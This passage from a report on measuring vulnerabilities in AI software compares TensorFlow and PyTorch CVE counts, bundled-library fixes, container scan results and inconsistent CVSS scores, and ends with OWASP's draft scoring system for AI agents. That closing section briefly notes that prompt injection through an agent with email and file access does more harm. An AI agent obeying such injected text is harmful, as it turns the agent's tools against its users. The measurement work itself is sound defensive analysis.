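The idea is more helpful within one project, mainly because it makes people read the list. TensorFlow had 17 titles with a failed CHECK in 2021 and 58 in 2022, after a year of constant repairs. New tools, including IvySyn, account for some of the increase. But Christou and colleagues found the same wrong assumptions about input shapes across the codebase, and the developers were adding the missing checks one operation at a time. A shared validation layer might have removed dozens of these flaws at once.

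The ACM author also proposes counting repeats by module, and the list includes some. EditDistance has advisories in 2021, 2022 and 2023. "Code injection in saved_model_cli", a flaw in a command-line tool for inspecting models, appears under the same title in 2021 and 2022. Two flaws of the same type in the same small tool are much better evidence of the quality of a fix than a score of 94%.

### The case for each policy

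The argument for PyTorch's policy, and for TensorFlow's current one, is that someone who can supply the model can already run code on the machine. Causing a crash with a badly shaped tensor gains them nothing extra, so the crash crosses no security boundary. If it gets a CVE record anyway, scanners report it and administrators schedule an update, which can delay fixes for flaws that matter.

TensorFlow's records give this some support. In June 2026, none of the 432 records was on CISA's list of exploited flaws, although 260 had public exploit code. Many of those exploits are probably the few lines of Python that TensorFlow's advisories print to reproduce a crash. The flaws' absence from CISA's list is weak evidence, because the list includes only flaws whose exploitation someone noticed and confirmed.

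There is also a good argument for TensorFlow's older habit of publishing nearly everything, because a framework's developers don't know how other companies will use their code. IBM told customers of Watson Discovery, a search product that contains TensorFlow, that attackers could exploit TensorFlow flaws by sending a specially crafted request. Without CVE numbers, IBM would have had a harder time finding out which flaws its product had inherited. TensorFlow also copied many of these fixes into older releases it still supported, and users of those releases learn from numbered advisories that they need a fix.

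Whether such a flaw is a vulnerability depends on who controls the arguments. Users of a deployed model usually choose the data and sometimes its shape, but rarely the settings of each operation. If `_remove_batch_dim` takes its position and value only from the developer's code, PyTorch's dangerous-looking write is a bug that no outsider can reach, but it is a serious vulnerability if some product passes those numbers through from a web request. IvySyn's demonstrations call the functions directly, so they don't show whether an outsider could control the arguments.

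Outside users can clearly trigger some crashes. One TensorFlow advisory from 2023, which GitLab reproduces, describes a simple model with a single standard layer. The model works normally on ordinary data, but a user can crash the whole program by sending an input with a dimension of size zero. Treating models as programs doesn't address this case, because the model is harmless and only the input is malicious. Both projects could keep their rule for malicious models and still publish advisories for crashes like this one. That seems better than either the 170 advisories of 2022 or a policy that leaves operators to discover the problem during an outage.

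## Bundled components and repeated fixes in TensorFlow releases

People also compare versions of TensorFlow by counting the fixes in their release notes. Each note lists the CVE records the new version addresses, but many of the fixes are to bundled components written by others, such as the file-transfer library curl or the database SQLite. When their developers fix a flaw, TensorFlow has to ship a newer copy. TensorFlow has also released the same fix several times, once for each older version it still supported.

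### Fixes in seven releases

TensorFlow's *Release 2.0.1* lists six CVE records. Only CVE-2020-5215 describes a flaw in TensorFlow's own code, a crash when a program converts text to a 16-bit number. Two others describe flaws in curl and three describe flaws in SQLite, and TensorFlow's developers addressed all five by updating the bundled copies of those libraries. The total is therefore a poor basis for judging TensorFlow's developers, because most of the flaws were in other people's code.

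The proportions are very different in TensorFlow's larger *Release 2.2.3*, which lists 114 records, 108 for TensorFlow's own code and six for curl. The table below adds five releases, in order of publication. The figures for 2.3.2 and 2.8.0 come from TensorFlow's *Release 2.11.0* file, which collects the notes of earlier versions. Those for 2.1.1 and 2.3.4 come from TensorFlow's *Release 2.1.1* and *Release 2.3.4*. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tensorflow* reproduces the note for 2.18.1, which came out in March 2025.

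| Release | CVE records | TensorFlow's own code | Bundled components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.1.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2.3.2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 2.2.3 | 114 | 108 | 6 |
| 2.3.4 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| 2.8.0 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| 2.18.1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Bundled components add between one and ten records to each of these releases, while TensorFlow's own code adds from none to 108. The high figures date from the period when outside researchers were searching TensorFlow heavily for bugs and the project published nearly every crash. In 2.18.1, all eight records are for curl.

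The split between own and bundled code isn't exact. One of the five "own" flaws in 2.3.2 is in code from Eigen, a mathematics library that TensorFlow includes. One of the four bundled flaws is in JUnit, a tool for testing Java programs, which a finished product is unlikely to run. The same release updated SQLite only to match the development version, and the note lists no CVE record for the update. If the newer SQLite contained security fixes, the count of nine leaves them out.

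The 114 records in the release note for TensorFlow 2.2.3 describe flaws that version fixed, so they are a reason to stop using 2.2.2 rather than a reason to avoid 2.2.3.

### One curl flaw counted as 1, 5 or 500

CVE-2019-5481, one of the two curl flaws in the note for 2.0.1, is a single mistake in curl's code. Suppose a company uses five products that each contain a flawed copy of curl, TensorFlow among them, and has installed each product on 100 machines. There are three reasonable ways to count the flaw:

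| Unit | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in curl itself | 1 | 1 |
| Products that contain the flaw | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| Installed copies | 1 × 5 × 100 | 500 |

Each number corresponds to a different group's work. Curl's developers write one patch, five vendors each ship an update, and the company's administrators replace 500 copies. If each product runs from a shared container image (a package containing a program and everything it needs to run), the administrators can rebuild five images and restart the containers, so 500 may overstate their work.

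Comparisons go wrong when they mix these units, which is easy to do with public databases. Safety, a database of flaws in Python packages, records CVE-2019-5481 as a TensorFlow vulnerability with its own identifier. It also repeats TensorFlow's curl and SQLite fixes under another package built from the same code. IBM's *Security Bulletin* for WML CE, a collection of machine-learning software, covers a flaw in SQLite because WML CE contains TensorFlow and TensorFlow contains SQLite. Someone who collects notices from the makers of all three could count this flaw three times.

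Bundling also distorts comparisons between frameworks. A framework that relies on the operating system's copy of curl has no curl fixes in its release notes, but a machine running it may have the same flaw. It makes sense to leave out bundled flaws when comparing how well two teams write code. A comparison of how exposed two machines are should include the operating system for both and count each flaw once per machine.

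### Bills of materials, VEX statements and reachability

A company can look for flaws in bundled components only if it knows what its products contain. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. A scanner compares this list with a vulnerability database and reports every match.

The list may be incomplete. Many tools build it from the records of a package manager, the program that installs software, and those records don't separately list libraries compiled into a larger program. If the list contains only "tensorflow 2.0.0", the scanner won't check for flaws in curl. Safety files curl flaws under TensorFlow's name, which helps in this case but inflates TensorFlow's count.

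*ORCA* (2025), a study of container scanners, found that every tool it covered failed to some extent on images with unusual contents. Amazon Inspector didn't analyse containers without an operating system, and Google Artifact Registry didn't analyse those without a package manager. On a dashboard, an unscanned image can then look much like one without flaws. The study recommends reporting file-system coverage, which reflects how many of an image's files the tool can trace to a known package. Its test images all came from one combination of Debian and Python packages, so the tools might perform differently on others.

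Even a complete bill of materials shows only that a component is present. The vendor can add a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which marks a product as affected by a listed flaw, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54232* page serves the same purpose for a flaw in the model server vLLM that could let an attacker replace an intended package with a malicious one while someone is building vLLM's container image. Red Hat states that its OpenShift AI product is not affected and that the flaw doesn't allow remote attacks on a running vLLM service. It discusses certain images of two other products separately, so a customer can't assume that the status of one Red Hat product applies to another.

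A vendor's VEX statement may be wrong, or it may be true of the product as shipped but false for a customer who has changed the settings. Vendors have an incentive to list few vulnerabilities, and one mistaken "not affected" can remove a real flaw from the scan results of every customer who relies on it. Still, the vendor usually knows how it built the product, while a scanner relies on guesswork.

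Reachability analysis checks whether a program can run the flawed code in a component it bundles. A static tool follows function calls from the points where outside input enters the program to see whether any path leads to the flawed code. A dynamic tool records which functions the program uses as it runs. For example, of the two curl flaws fixed in TensorFlow 2.0.1, CVE-2019-5481 is in curl's code for FTP with Kerberos logins, and CVE-2019-5482 is in its code for TFTP, an old file-transfer protocol. TensorFlow mainly uses curl to read files from cloud storage over HTTPS, so an attacker probably couldn't trigger either flaw through TensorFlow.

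Both methods can give the wrong answer. Python programs often choose which function to call while they run, so a static tool may miss a real path and report dangerous code as unreachable. It may also report a path that no input could take. A dynamic tool misses any function that wasn't called during the test.

Reachability can also change without a software update. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in vLLM that lets a user crash the server by sending a 1×1 pixel image. The attack works only when the server runs an Idefics3 model. On a server with a text-only model, the flawed code is installed but doesn't run. If the operator switches to an Idefics3 model, any user who can send it images can crash the server.

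### Scans of AI container images

Container images for AI products usually include parts of an operating system, the Python language and a large number of libraries. RAGFlow, a program that lets a language model answer questions from a company's documents, is a typical case. The scan page *docker.io/infiniflow/ragflow:v0.26.1 linux/amd64* gives the results of Trivy, an open-source scanner, for 18 June 2026:

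| Findings | All | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu operating-system packages | 233 | 7 |
| Other software in the image | 81 | 44 |
| Total | 314 | 51 |

The operating system accounts for 74% of all findings but only 14% of the serious ones. A team that moved RAGFlow to a smaller operating system could cut the total by more than half and still have most of the high and critical findings.

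The scan doesn't test reachability, so the number of findings an attacker could reach is unknown. An older study gives a rough idea of how much flawed code an AI container may contain but not need. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) measured "bloat", meaning contents the workload doesn't need, in 15 machine-learning containers. Bloat made up as much as 80% of some containers and increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to 99%. Taken literally, the 99% figure means that about half of the known flaws in the worst container were in unneeded software. That share doesn't measure reachability, because an attacker who has already broken in can use a tool the product never runs, and needed software also contains functions that are never called.

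The same study found very few CVE records for the machine-learning packages themselves and called for more scrutiny of them. A low number of findings in the AI libraries of an image like RAGFlow's may therefore only mean that few people have looked for vulnerabilities in them.

Chainguard's *vllm-openai* page, for a hardened image of vLLM, lists seven findings. One of the packages in the image has a version dated 30 October 2026, so the results are recent. Five findings are in system packages (SQLite, the C library, Perl and two in Python), two are in the Python packaging tool setuptools, and none are in vLLM. The difference between 314 findings and seven largely reflects how the two makers assemble an image, and is little evidence of whether RAGFlow or vLLM has the better code.

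Adding up scans of related images can count the same flaw more than once. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, publishes scans of its own images. One Dify *Scanner* page lists two critical findings, and Dify's *Scanner* page for an image named "api-insecure" lists five. Both flaws on the first page also appear on the second, so the total is five distinct critical flaws, not seven. Scans of a single image can also contain duplicates. A notice from a US defence software repository, repo1.dso.mil's *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, reports 33 new findings in a PyTorch 2.6.0 image, and the first two rows have the same CVE number.

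Scanners also often disagree with one another. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 widely used images of all kinds, which account for 84.7% of recorded Docker Hub downloads. Of the distinct vulnerabilities found by their three tools that look for known vulnerabilities, only 2.7% were reported by all three, and 66.8% by just one. The researchers conclude that a single scanner's count depends largely on the scanner. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in naming or matching rather than detection, but those differences also affect the counts. The RAGFlow results come from Trivy, Dify's from Docker Scout and the defence repository's from Anchore, so their totals are not a sound basis for ranking those images.

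### The same fix in several branches

TensorFlow has often supported several versions at once, each with its own branch of the code. When the developers fix a flaw in the newest code, they may copy the fix into the older branches, which is called backporting. Users who can't move to a new version then get the fix without other changes that might break their programs.

It also means that the same fixes appear in several release notes. Versions 1.15.5, 2.0.4, 2.1.3, 2.2.2 and 2.3.2 all list the same nine CVE records. A later round, in versions 2.3.4, 2.4.3 and 2.5.1, repeats one list of 62:

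5 × 9 + 3 × 62 = 231 fixes listed

9 + 62 = 71 distinct CVE records

Adding up the fixes in these eight notes therefore gives more than three times the real number. A project that told everybody to install the newest version would have listed each fix once, so it would look better by this measure while doing less for its users. TensorFlow moved in that direction. In a note about flaws from 2023, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the project recommends the latest version and tells other users to patch the flaws themselves.

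Counting each CVE number once removes most of the repetition but can hide repeated work. The release notes for versions 2.4.4 and 2.5.2 list a fix for CVE-2021-41208, a lack of input checks in the code for boosted trees, an older machine-learning method. The notes for versions 2.7.1 and 2.8.0 then list a fix for "more issues" under the same number. CVE-2021-41197 and CVE-2021-41206 also reappear in the later notes. TensorFlow removed the boosted-tree code in version 2.9.0 for security reasons, which also eliminated any undiscovered flaws in it that no fix count includes.

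Backports can make the release notes for two versions released on the same night look very different. According to TensorFlow's *Releases* page, 2.18.1 came out 67 minutes before 2.19.0 in March 2025. Only the note for 2.18.1 has a security section, which includes the eight curl flaws. Most likely, the developers had already updated curl in the main code, from which they made 2.19.0, and mentioned the update only where they had to copy it into an older branch. Comparing the versions of curl in the two releases would test this explanation.

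### Old and new versions

Version 2.2.3 was the last release of the 2.2 line. The next round of fixes, in 2.3.4 and two newer branches, repaired 58 flaws in TensorFlow's own code. Version 2.2.3 probably has many of these flaws because the branches share so much code. The number of known flaws in the 2.2 line kept growing after support ended and its fix count stopped increasing.

Old versions collect known flaws in this way. The curl project keeps a page for each release, and by May 2024 the page for version 7.64.0, from February 2019, listed 44 security problems, although that version's code hadn't changed. A version released last week has few known flaws because hardly anyone has had time to examine it, so simply comparing the number of known flaws nearly always favours the newest version.

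One remedy is to compare versions at the same age. Suppose version 1 of a program came out three years ago and version 2 came out six months ago. A tracker lists 90 known flaws for version 1 and 20 for version 2, but version 1 had only 12 when it was six months old. Version 2 therefore has the higher count at equal ages, although the current totals make version 1 look worse.

A cruder correction is to divide the number of flaws by the version's age, which gives 2.5 flaws a month for version 1 and 3.3 for version 2. This assumes that people find flaws at a steady rate, but a single research campaign can produce most of a year's records, as happened with TensorFlow in 2021.

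Equal ages don't mean equal searches, however. Version 2 spent its first six months in a period when AI tools were finding far more flaws than before, which could easily explain the difference between 12 and 20. A second comparison deals with this by using the same calendar months for both versions. Suppose that in the last six months researchers disclosed 27 flaws in the program:

| Flaws disclosed in the last six months | Number |
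|---|---|
| In both versions | 15 |
| Only in version 1 | 7 |
| Only in version 2 | 5 |

The same search found 22 of these flaws in version 1 and 20 in version 2, so the totals are about equal. The breakdown is more useful. Between the versions, developers fixed or removed the code behind seven flaws, and new code introduced five. The other 15 flaws are in both versions, so they don't help determine which is better.

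This second method is also biased, because researchers prefer to test the current version and tend to miss flaws that exist only in the old one. The true number for version 1 is probably higher than seven. A fair test would run the same tools on both versions for the same length of time.

The release notes for two neighbouring TensorFlow versions, 2.7.1 and 2.8.0, have 59 vulnerability records in common. The 2.8.0 notes have one more, for an invalid memory access in the function `RunForwardTypeInference`, presumably because the flaw was in code that the 2.7 line didn't have.

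Scan dates also matter when comparing versions. *docker.io/infiniflow/ragflow:v0.26.0 linux/amd64* (2026) lists 276 Trivy findings for the previous version of RAGFlow, compared with 314 for the version discussed above, but the scans took place six days apart. Of the 38 extra findings, 28 are in Ubuntu packages. The new version may have added packages, or the scanner's database may have gained records in those six days. Scanning both images on the same day with the same database would show which explanation is correct.

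### Wrong version ranges

These comparisons all depend on knowing which versions a flaw affects. A CVE record or advisory usually gives a range, but the first or last version in that range is often wrong.

The lower end of a range of affected versions is harder to establish, because someone must find out when the flaw entered the code. The vLLM record for the one-pixel image gives both ends, from version 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.12.0, but many ranges have no lower end. A typical range for a TensorFlow flaw from 2022 covers everything below 2.7.4, plus the early releases of 2.8 and 2.9. This includes version 1.14.0 from 2019, whether or not anyone has tested it for the flaw.

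In the invented example, suppose the records for the five new flaws in version 2 had no lower end and covered "all versions before the fix". Version 1 would then wrongly appear to have those flaws too. Its count would rise from 22 to 27 while version 2 stayed at 20, so the upgrade would seem to have removed seven flaws and added none.

Errors at the upper end of an affected version range make a flawed version look safe. The release note for TensorFlow 2.0.1 lists CVE-2019-19645, a SQLite flaw, as fixed by an update to SQLite 3.30.01. Safety lists the same flaw as fixed in TensorFlow 1.15.3, 2.0.2 and 2.1.1, which moved to SQLite 3.31.01. Apparently the earlier update didn't contain the fix. If so, a scanner that relied on the 2.0.1 note would have marked that version safe while it still had the flaw. Version 2.5.2 may have a similar problem, because there was a second round of boosted-tree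 fixes.

Operating-system distributors also backport fixes. Ubuntu may fix a flaw in an old version of a library and change only the last part of the version number. A scanner that compares only the main part with the upstream version that fixed the flaw will then report a flaw that is no longer there.

The RAGFlow scan contains a related error. The image includes an old copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, from the 1.1.1 series. Trivy reports it as vulnerable to CVE-2022-3602, with high severity, and lists a 3.0.5 package as the fixed version. But that flaw existed only in the 3.0 series. Trivy seems to have reported a match because 1.1.1 is lower than 3.0.5. This false match is one of only seven operating-system findings in the image rated high or critical.

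Someone comparing two versions can often check the affected version ranges directly. Anyone can run the crash examples from TensorFlow's advisories on both versions. For bundled components, they can check the copy in each release against the component maker's list of affected versions. If there are hundreds of flaws, checking a random sample of about 30 gives a rough error rate. If that rate is larger than the difference between the versions, the comparison can't show which one has fewer flaws.

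## Severity scores and the PyTorch model-loading flaw

A raw count gives a crash the same weight as a takeover of the whole machine, so many people weight each record by its CVSS severity score. How much this helps depends on how reliable the scores are. The published scores for CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in how PyTorch loads model files, differ by about six points.

### The flaw and its fix

PyTorch traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's standard way of turning objects into a file. Python rebuilds the objects by following instructions in the file, which can include calls to almost any function on the machine, so loading a stranger's model can run the stranger's code. PyTorch's defence was a loading option called `weights_only`, which should make the loader rebuild only numbers and a few other harmless kinds of data, and refuse everything else.

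Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code even with the option on. According to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), PyTorch's documentation called the option safe, and people used it as a precaution because they knew the ordinary loader was unsafe.

PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, which affects versions up to 2.5.1. In those versions, no loading option makes untrusted files safe, because the flaw is in the option meant to protect against them. Anyone who can't update should load only files from sources they trust.

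### Calculating a version 3.1 score

FIRST, a US non-profit, maintains CVSS. In version 3.1, the scorer chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, which are meant to describe the flaw itself and stay the same for every user. Most of the values have a numerical weight:

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can attack from | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
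| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses into components with a separate security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
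| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | How much the attacker can read, alter or disrupt (three metrics) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If the scope is unchanged, the score is the sum of two parts:

**impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]**

**exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI**

The letters stand for the weights of the metrics in the table. The sum is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores zero. If the scope changes, the impact equation is different, some privilege weights are higher, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are "low", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high", and 9.0 and above "critical".

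The full set of answers is called a vector. GCVE (2025) reproduces the NVD's vector for the PyTorch flaw, which has the worst value for every metric except scope:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

### Three scores for one flaw

Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch* (2025) lists two vectors for the flaw. The version 4.0 vector is worth 9.3. The version 3.1 vector has high attack complexity, no effect on confidentiality or availability, and a low effect on integrity:

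impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 × 0.78 × 1)] = 1.41

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

The sum is 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7. The vector also includes optional "temporal" metrics, which record that demonstration code exists (a factor of 0.94) and that an official fix is available (0.95). These reduce the score to 3.4. The flaw is therefore critical under one vector on the page and low under the other.

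NVD used the same version 3.1 formula and got 9.8, so the difference comes from the answers. Raising only the attack complexity in NVD's vector lowers the score to 8.1, changing only the three impact answers lowers it to 5.3, and making both changes lowers it to 3.7. The impact answers are the hardest to defend, because an attacker who can run any code can usually read files and stop programs. Fluid Attacks labels the flaw "critical", so its low vector is probably a mistake or an automatic default. But a tool that uses only Fluid Attacks' version 3.1 score would put the flaw near the bottom of its list.

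The project's own score is much closer to NVD's. GitHub, which issued the CVE record for PyTorch's advisory, published a CVSS version 4.0 score of 9.3 on 18 April 2025. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), NVD's version 3.1 score of 9.8 followed on 28 May. GitHub and NVD gave the same answer to every question that the two versions share, so the half-point difference comes from the different versions.

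FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* removes the scope metric and rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. It adds a metric for attack requirements, meaning conditions that must already exist in the target, and splits user interaction into passive and active. It also replaces the scoring formula with a table. The scorer's answers place a flaw in one of 270 groups that experts ranked by severity, and the table gives a score for that group, which is then adjusted slightly for where the flaw falls within it.

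Version 4.0 scoring also uses the worst-case value for any metric the scorer leaves blank. The scorer left exploit maturity blank for the PyTorch flaw, so, as CVELogic's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) explains, the 9.3 is calculated as though attackers were already using the flaw. CISA's assessment on the day of publication recorded no exploitation.

GitHub and NVD both rate the PyTorch flaw as exploitable over the network without user interaction. Other scorers might dispute this, because a person or program has to load the malicious file. In FIRST's published examples, a malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat counts as a local attack that requires user interaction. If the PyTorch flaw were rated the same way on those two points, it would score 7.8.

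The higher score is reasonable for a library, though. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case when they don't know how other programs will use a library. The score of 9.8 fits a website that automatically loads models uploaded by strangers, but the risk is much lower for a laboratory that loads only its own files. Ubuntu rates the flaw as medium priority for its own users.

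### How consistently people score

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested whether experienced scorers agree. They recruited 196 CVSS users with an average of six and a half years' experience using it. Each person scored four of eight flaws with version 3.1. They focused on the attack vector, user interaction and scope metrics, which experts had told them caused disagreement, and took the correct answers from FIRST's own examples.

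The Acrobat flaw is the closest of the eight to a malicious model file. About 60% correctly chose local for it, and about 40% chose network. For a flaw that planted malicious code in a web page, 58% agreed with FIRST that the victim's visit to the page counted as user interaction. On scope, about 60% answered "unchanged" for each of five flaws, whether or not that was correct.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two they hadn't seen. This time, 68% of them gave at least one repeated flaw a different severity. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upward and 24 downward. This looks more like noise than like people learning to be stricter.

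Years of experience made no measurable difference to scoring accuracy. Participants who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. One participant admitted to choosing an unsuitable attack vector to get the low score that felt right.

These figures probably overstate disagreement across all flaws, because the researchers chose metrics known to cause trouble. But two earlier studies they summarise, which drew flaws at random, also found inconsistent scoring. In Holm and Afridi's survey of 384 people, 38% of ratings under version 2 differed in severity from NVD's. Allodi and colleagues asked 73 people to score 30 flaws. Scores varied widely even among security experts, although computer science students without security training did worse.

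Organisations also disagree on how to score the same vulnerability. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 05/28/2025* (2025) compares the values NVD and GitHub gave to eight metrics in each of 40 records. The two agree in 284 of the 320 comparisons (88.8%), but only 20 of the 40 records match on all eight metrics. Scope accounts for 11 of the 36 differences, more than any other metric.

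Small differences in how analysts rate a flaw can move it into another severity band. For CVE-2024-29901, GitHub rated the effects on confidentiality and integrity as low and on availability as none. NVD's analyst rated all three as high because the description listed no limiting factors. GitHub's ratings give a medium score of 4.8, while NVD's give a high score of 8.1. Christey and Martin described this effect of vague disclosures.

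NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 05/16/2025* (2025) gives an agreement rate of only 68.1%, or between two and three differences per record. VulDB is the private database that issued the disputed PyTorch crash record discussed earlier. NVD's answers aren't necessarily right, and its analysts may know less about a product than the product's maker does. But a comparison of two products shouldn't use VulDB's scores for one and GitHub's for the other.

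### Two PyTorch records that inflate the total

CVE-2024-7804 concerns PyTorch's feature for running work across several machines. On 20 March 2025, the bug-bounty platform huntr published the record with a score of 9.8, because an attacker could send the feature a malicious object and run code. Under PyTorch's policy, this isn't a vulnerability. Huntr withdrew the record on 1 April because, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025), it described known functionality.

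Some databases still show a score for CVE-2024-7804 even though the record was withdrawn. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) shows 2.6 beside the rejection notice, while Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-7804 torch* still lists it as critical with the original vector. GCVE (2025) reproduces a French government bulletin about VMware's Tanzu software that includes the CVE number and is dated almost three months after the withdrawal. A person totalling PyTorch's scores could therefore add 9.8, 2.6 or nothing, depending on the database. An older record for the same feature, CVE-2024-5480, had a score of 10.0 before its numbering authority withdrew it as well.

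CVE-2025-46152 describes a real bug, but it probably isn't a vulnerability. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-201* (2025) describes a function in PyTorch 2.6.0 that shifts the binary digits of a number to the right. The function returned the wrong result for some out-of-bounds shift amounts. PyTorch fixed the bug in version 2.7.0. A wrong number could matter if a program used it for a security decision, but the description doesn't mention any way for an attacker to benefit.

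OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-46152* (2025) gives the bug a score of 5.3. The vector describes an attacker on the network who can partly disrupt a service but not affect data integrity, which is an odd description of a bug that produces a wrong answer. The record also labels the bug an out-of-bounds write, a memory error, most likely because somebody read "out-of-bounds values" in the description as a reference to memory. In cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-46152* (2025), the source identifier attached to the score belongs to CISA's programme for adding data to CVE records.

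Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46152* (2025) gives the same bug a score of 2.5. It describes a local attacker with an account who can slightly affect data integrity, and classifies the bug as an incorrect bit shift. This is a better description, although it still assumes an attacker.

The severity scores for the three PyTorch records in this section can add up to very different totals for the same code. The highest published vectors give 9.8 + 9.8 + 5.3 = 24.9. Using Fluid Attacks' low vector for the loading flaw, zero for the withdrawn record and Red Hat's score for the wrong result gives 3.7 + 0 + 2.5 = 6.2, about a quarter as much.

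### Sums, means and counts of serious flaws

Even if scores were perfectly consistent, severity totals wouldn't be comparable, because vendors can publish different shares of the flaws they fix. Suppose two products, C and D, have code of equal quality. Each vendor finds and fixes 25 flaws: two that score 9.8, three crashes that score 7.5, and 20 minor ones that score 5.3. C's vendor publishes all 25, but D's vendor publishes only the five most serious.

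| Measure | Product C | Product D |
|---|---|---|
| Published records | 25 | 5 |
| Sum of scores | 148.1 | 42.1 |
| Mean score | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Records scoring 7.0 or more | 5 | 5 |

C looks five times as bad as D by raw count and three and a half times as bad by the sum of severity scores. Severity weighting therefore reduces the bias here, but it doesn't remove it. The sum is the count multiplied by the mean score, so anything that inflates the count also inflates the sum.

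D looks worse by mean score, although users of both products faced the same flaws. C's vendor lowered its mean from 8.4 to 5.9 by publishing minor flaws. A vendor judged by its mean score could improve that score by requesting CVE numbers for trivial bugs.

The count of serious flaws gives the right answer in this example because the two vendors treat serious flaws alike. It would fail if C's team searched harder and found five more serious flaws that D also has. C's count would double to ten, though its code is no worse. Differences in scoring can also move flaws across the threshold. If D's scorers decided the three crashes required user interaction, each would score 6.5, and D's count would fall from five to two.

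A more basic problem with sums and means is that CVSS points aren't units of harm. Two flaws that score 5.3 add up to 10.6, more than any single flaw can score, but two wrong numerical results do less damage than a complete takeover. The gap between minor and major flaws looks so small because the formula adds exploitability to impact. In a score of 5.3 for an easy network attack, 3.9 points come from exploitability and only 1.4 from impact. The corresponding 9.8 has the same exploitability and about four times the impact, but its total is less than twice as high.

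The scores are better treated as a ranking. A flaw scored 9.8 should be worse than one scored 5.3, but by an unknown amount. Even the ranking is uncertain when different people assigned the scores. A fairer comparison would have the same people score both products' flaws under the same rules, then report how many flaws fall in each severity band and describe the critical ones individually.

### NIST's decision to score fewer records

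Until recently, NIST, which runs NVD, scored every submitted CVE record, even if the numbering authority had already scored it. NVD was close to a common scorer because its analysts, though sometimes wrong or inconsistent, applied one set of rules to many vendors' flaws.

In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own score to records that already have one from the numbering authority, though users can request a second score by email. It also began limiting which records get extra data, and it now reanalyses a changed record only if it knows that the change materially affects the data it added.

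NIST made the change because of NVD's workload. NVD's staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST moved unprocessed records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and may return to some of them as resources allow. At a conference on the day of the change, NIST's Harold Booth said the ability to keep up was "just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

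NIST justified dropping second scores by arguing that they duplicated work. This is persuasive for numbering authorities that score carefully, and analysts' time is probably better spent on flaws that attackers use. But fewer vendors' scores get an independent check as a result. Half of the GitHub records in NVD's comparison contained at least one difference, and a vendor scoring its own product has an interest in the result.

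GitHub gave the PyTorch loading flaw only a version 4.0 score, and NVD added a version 3.1 score 40 days later. Under the new rules, NVD wouldn't routinely add the second score. A company that filters flaws in AI libraries by version 3.1 score might then miss a critical flaw like this one, or rely on another database whose vector gives it a score of 3.7.

The effect will vary among AI projects. PyTorch may still qualify for NVD's full treatment if federal agencies use it, but a small agent framework that no agency uses is less likely to. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some potentially high-impact flaws.

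Differences between scoring sources also affect comparisons over time. If a library's mean severity changes after April 2026, the reason may be that GitHub, VulDB or CISA now supplies scores that NVD used to supply. An analyst can avoid this by using one source's scores for the whole period, or by rescoring a sample of old and new records.

### Scoring flaws in AI agents

CVSS can describe a malicious model file fairly well, because loading the file leads to ordinary code execution. It is less suited to AI agents, where the harm from a flaw depends on what the agent is allowed to do. For example, a prompt injection may do far more harm through a chatbot that can send email and change files than through one that only answers questions.

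OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for this. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March 2026. The method starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score and raises it according to ten features of the agent:

- autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, and use of information about its surroundings
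- unpredictability, opacity, and memory that lasts between sessions
- changing identities, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself

The scorer gives each feature 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up, for a maximum of 10. The calculation is then:

**uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (feature total / 10) × threat multiplier**

**AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor**

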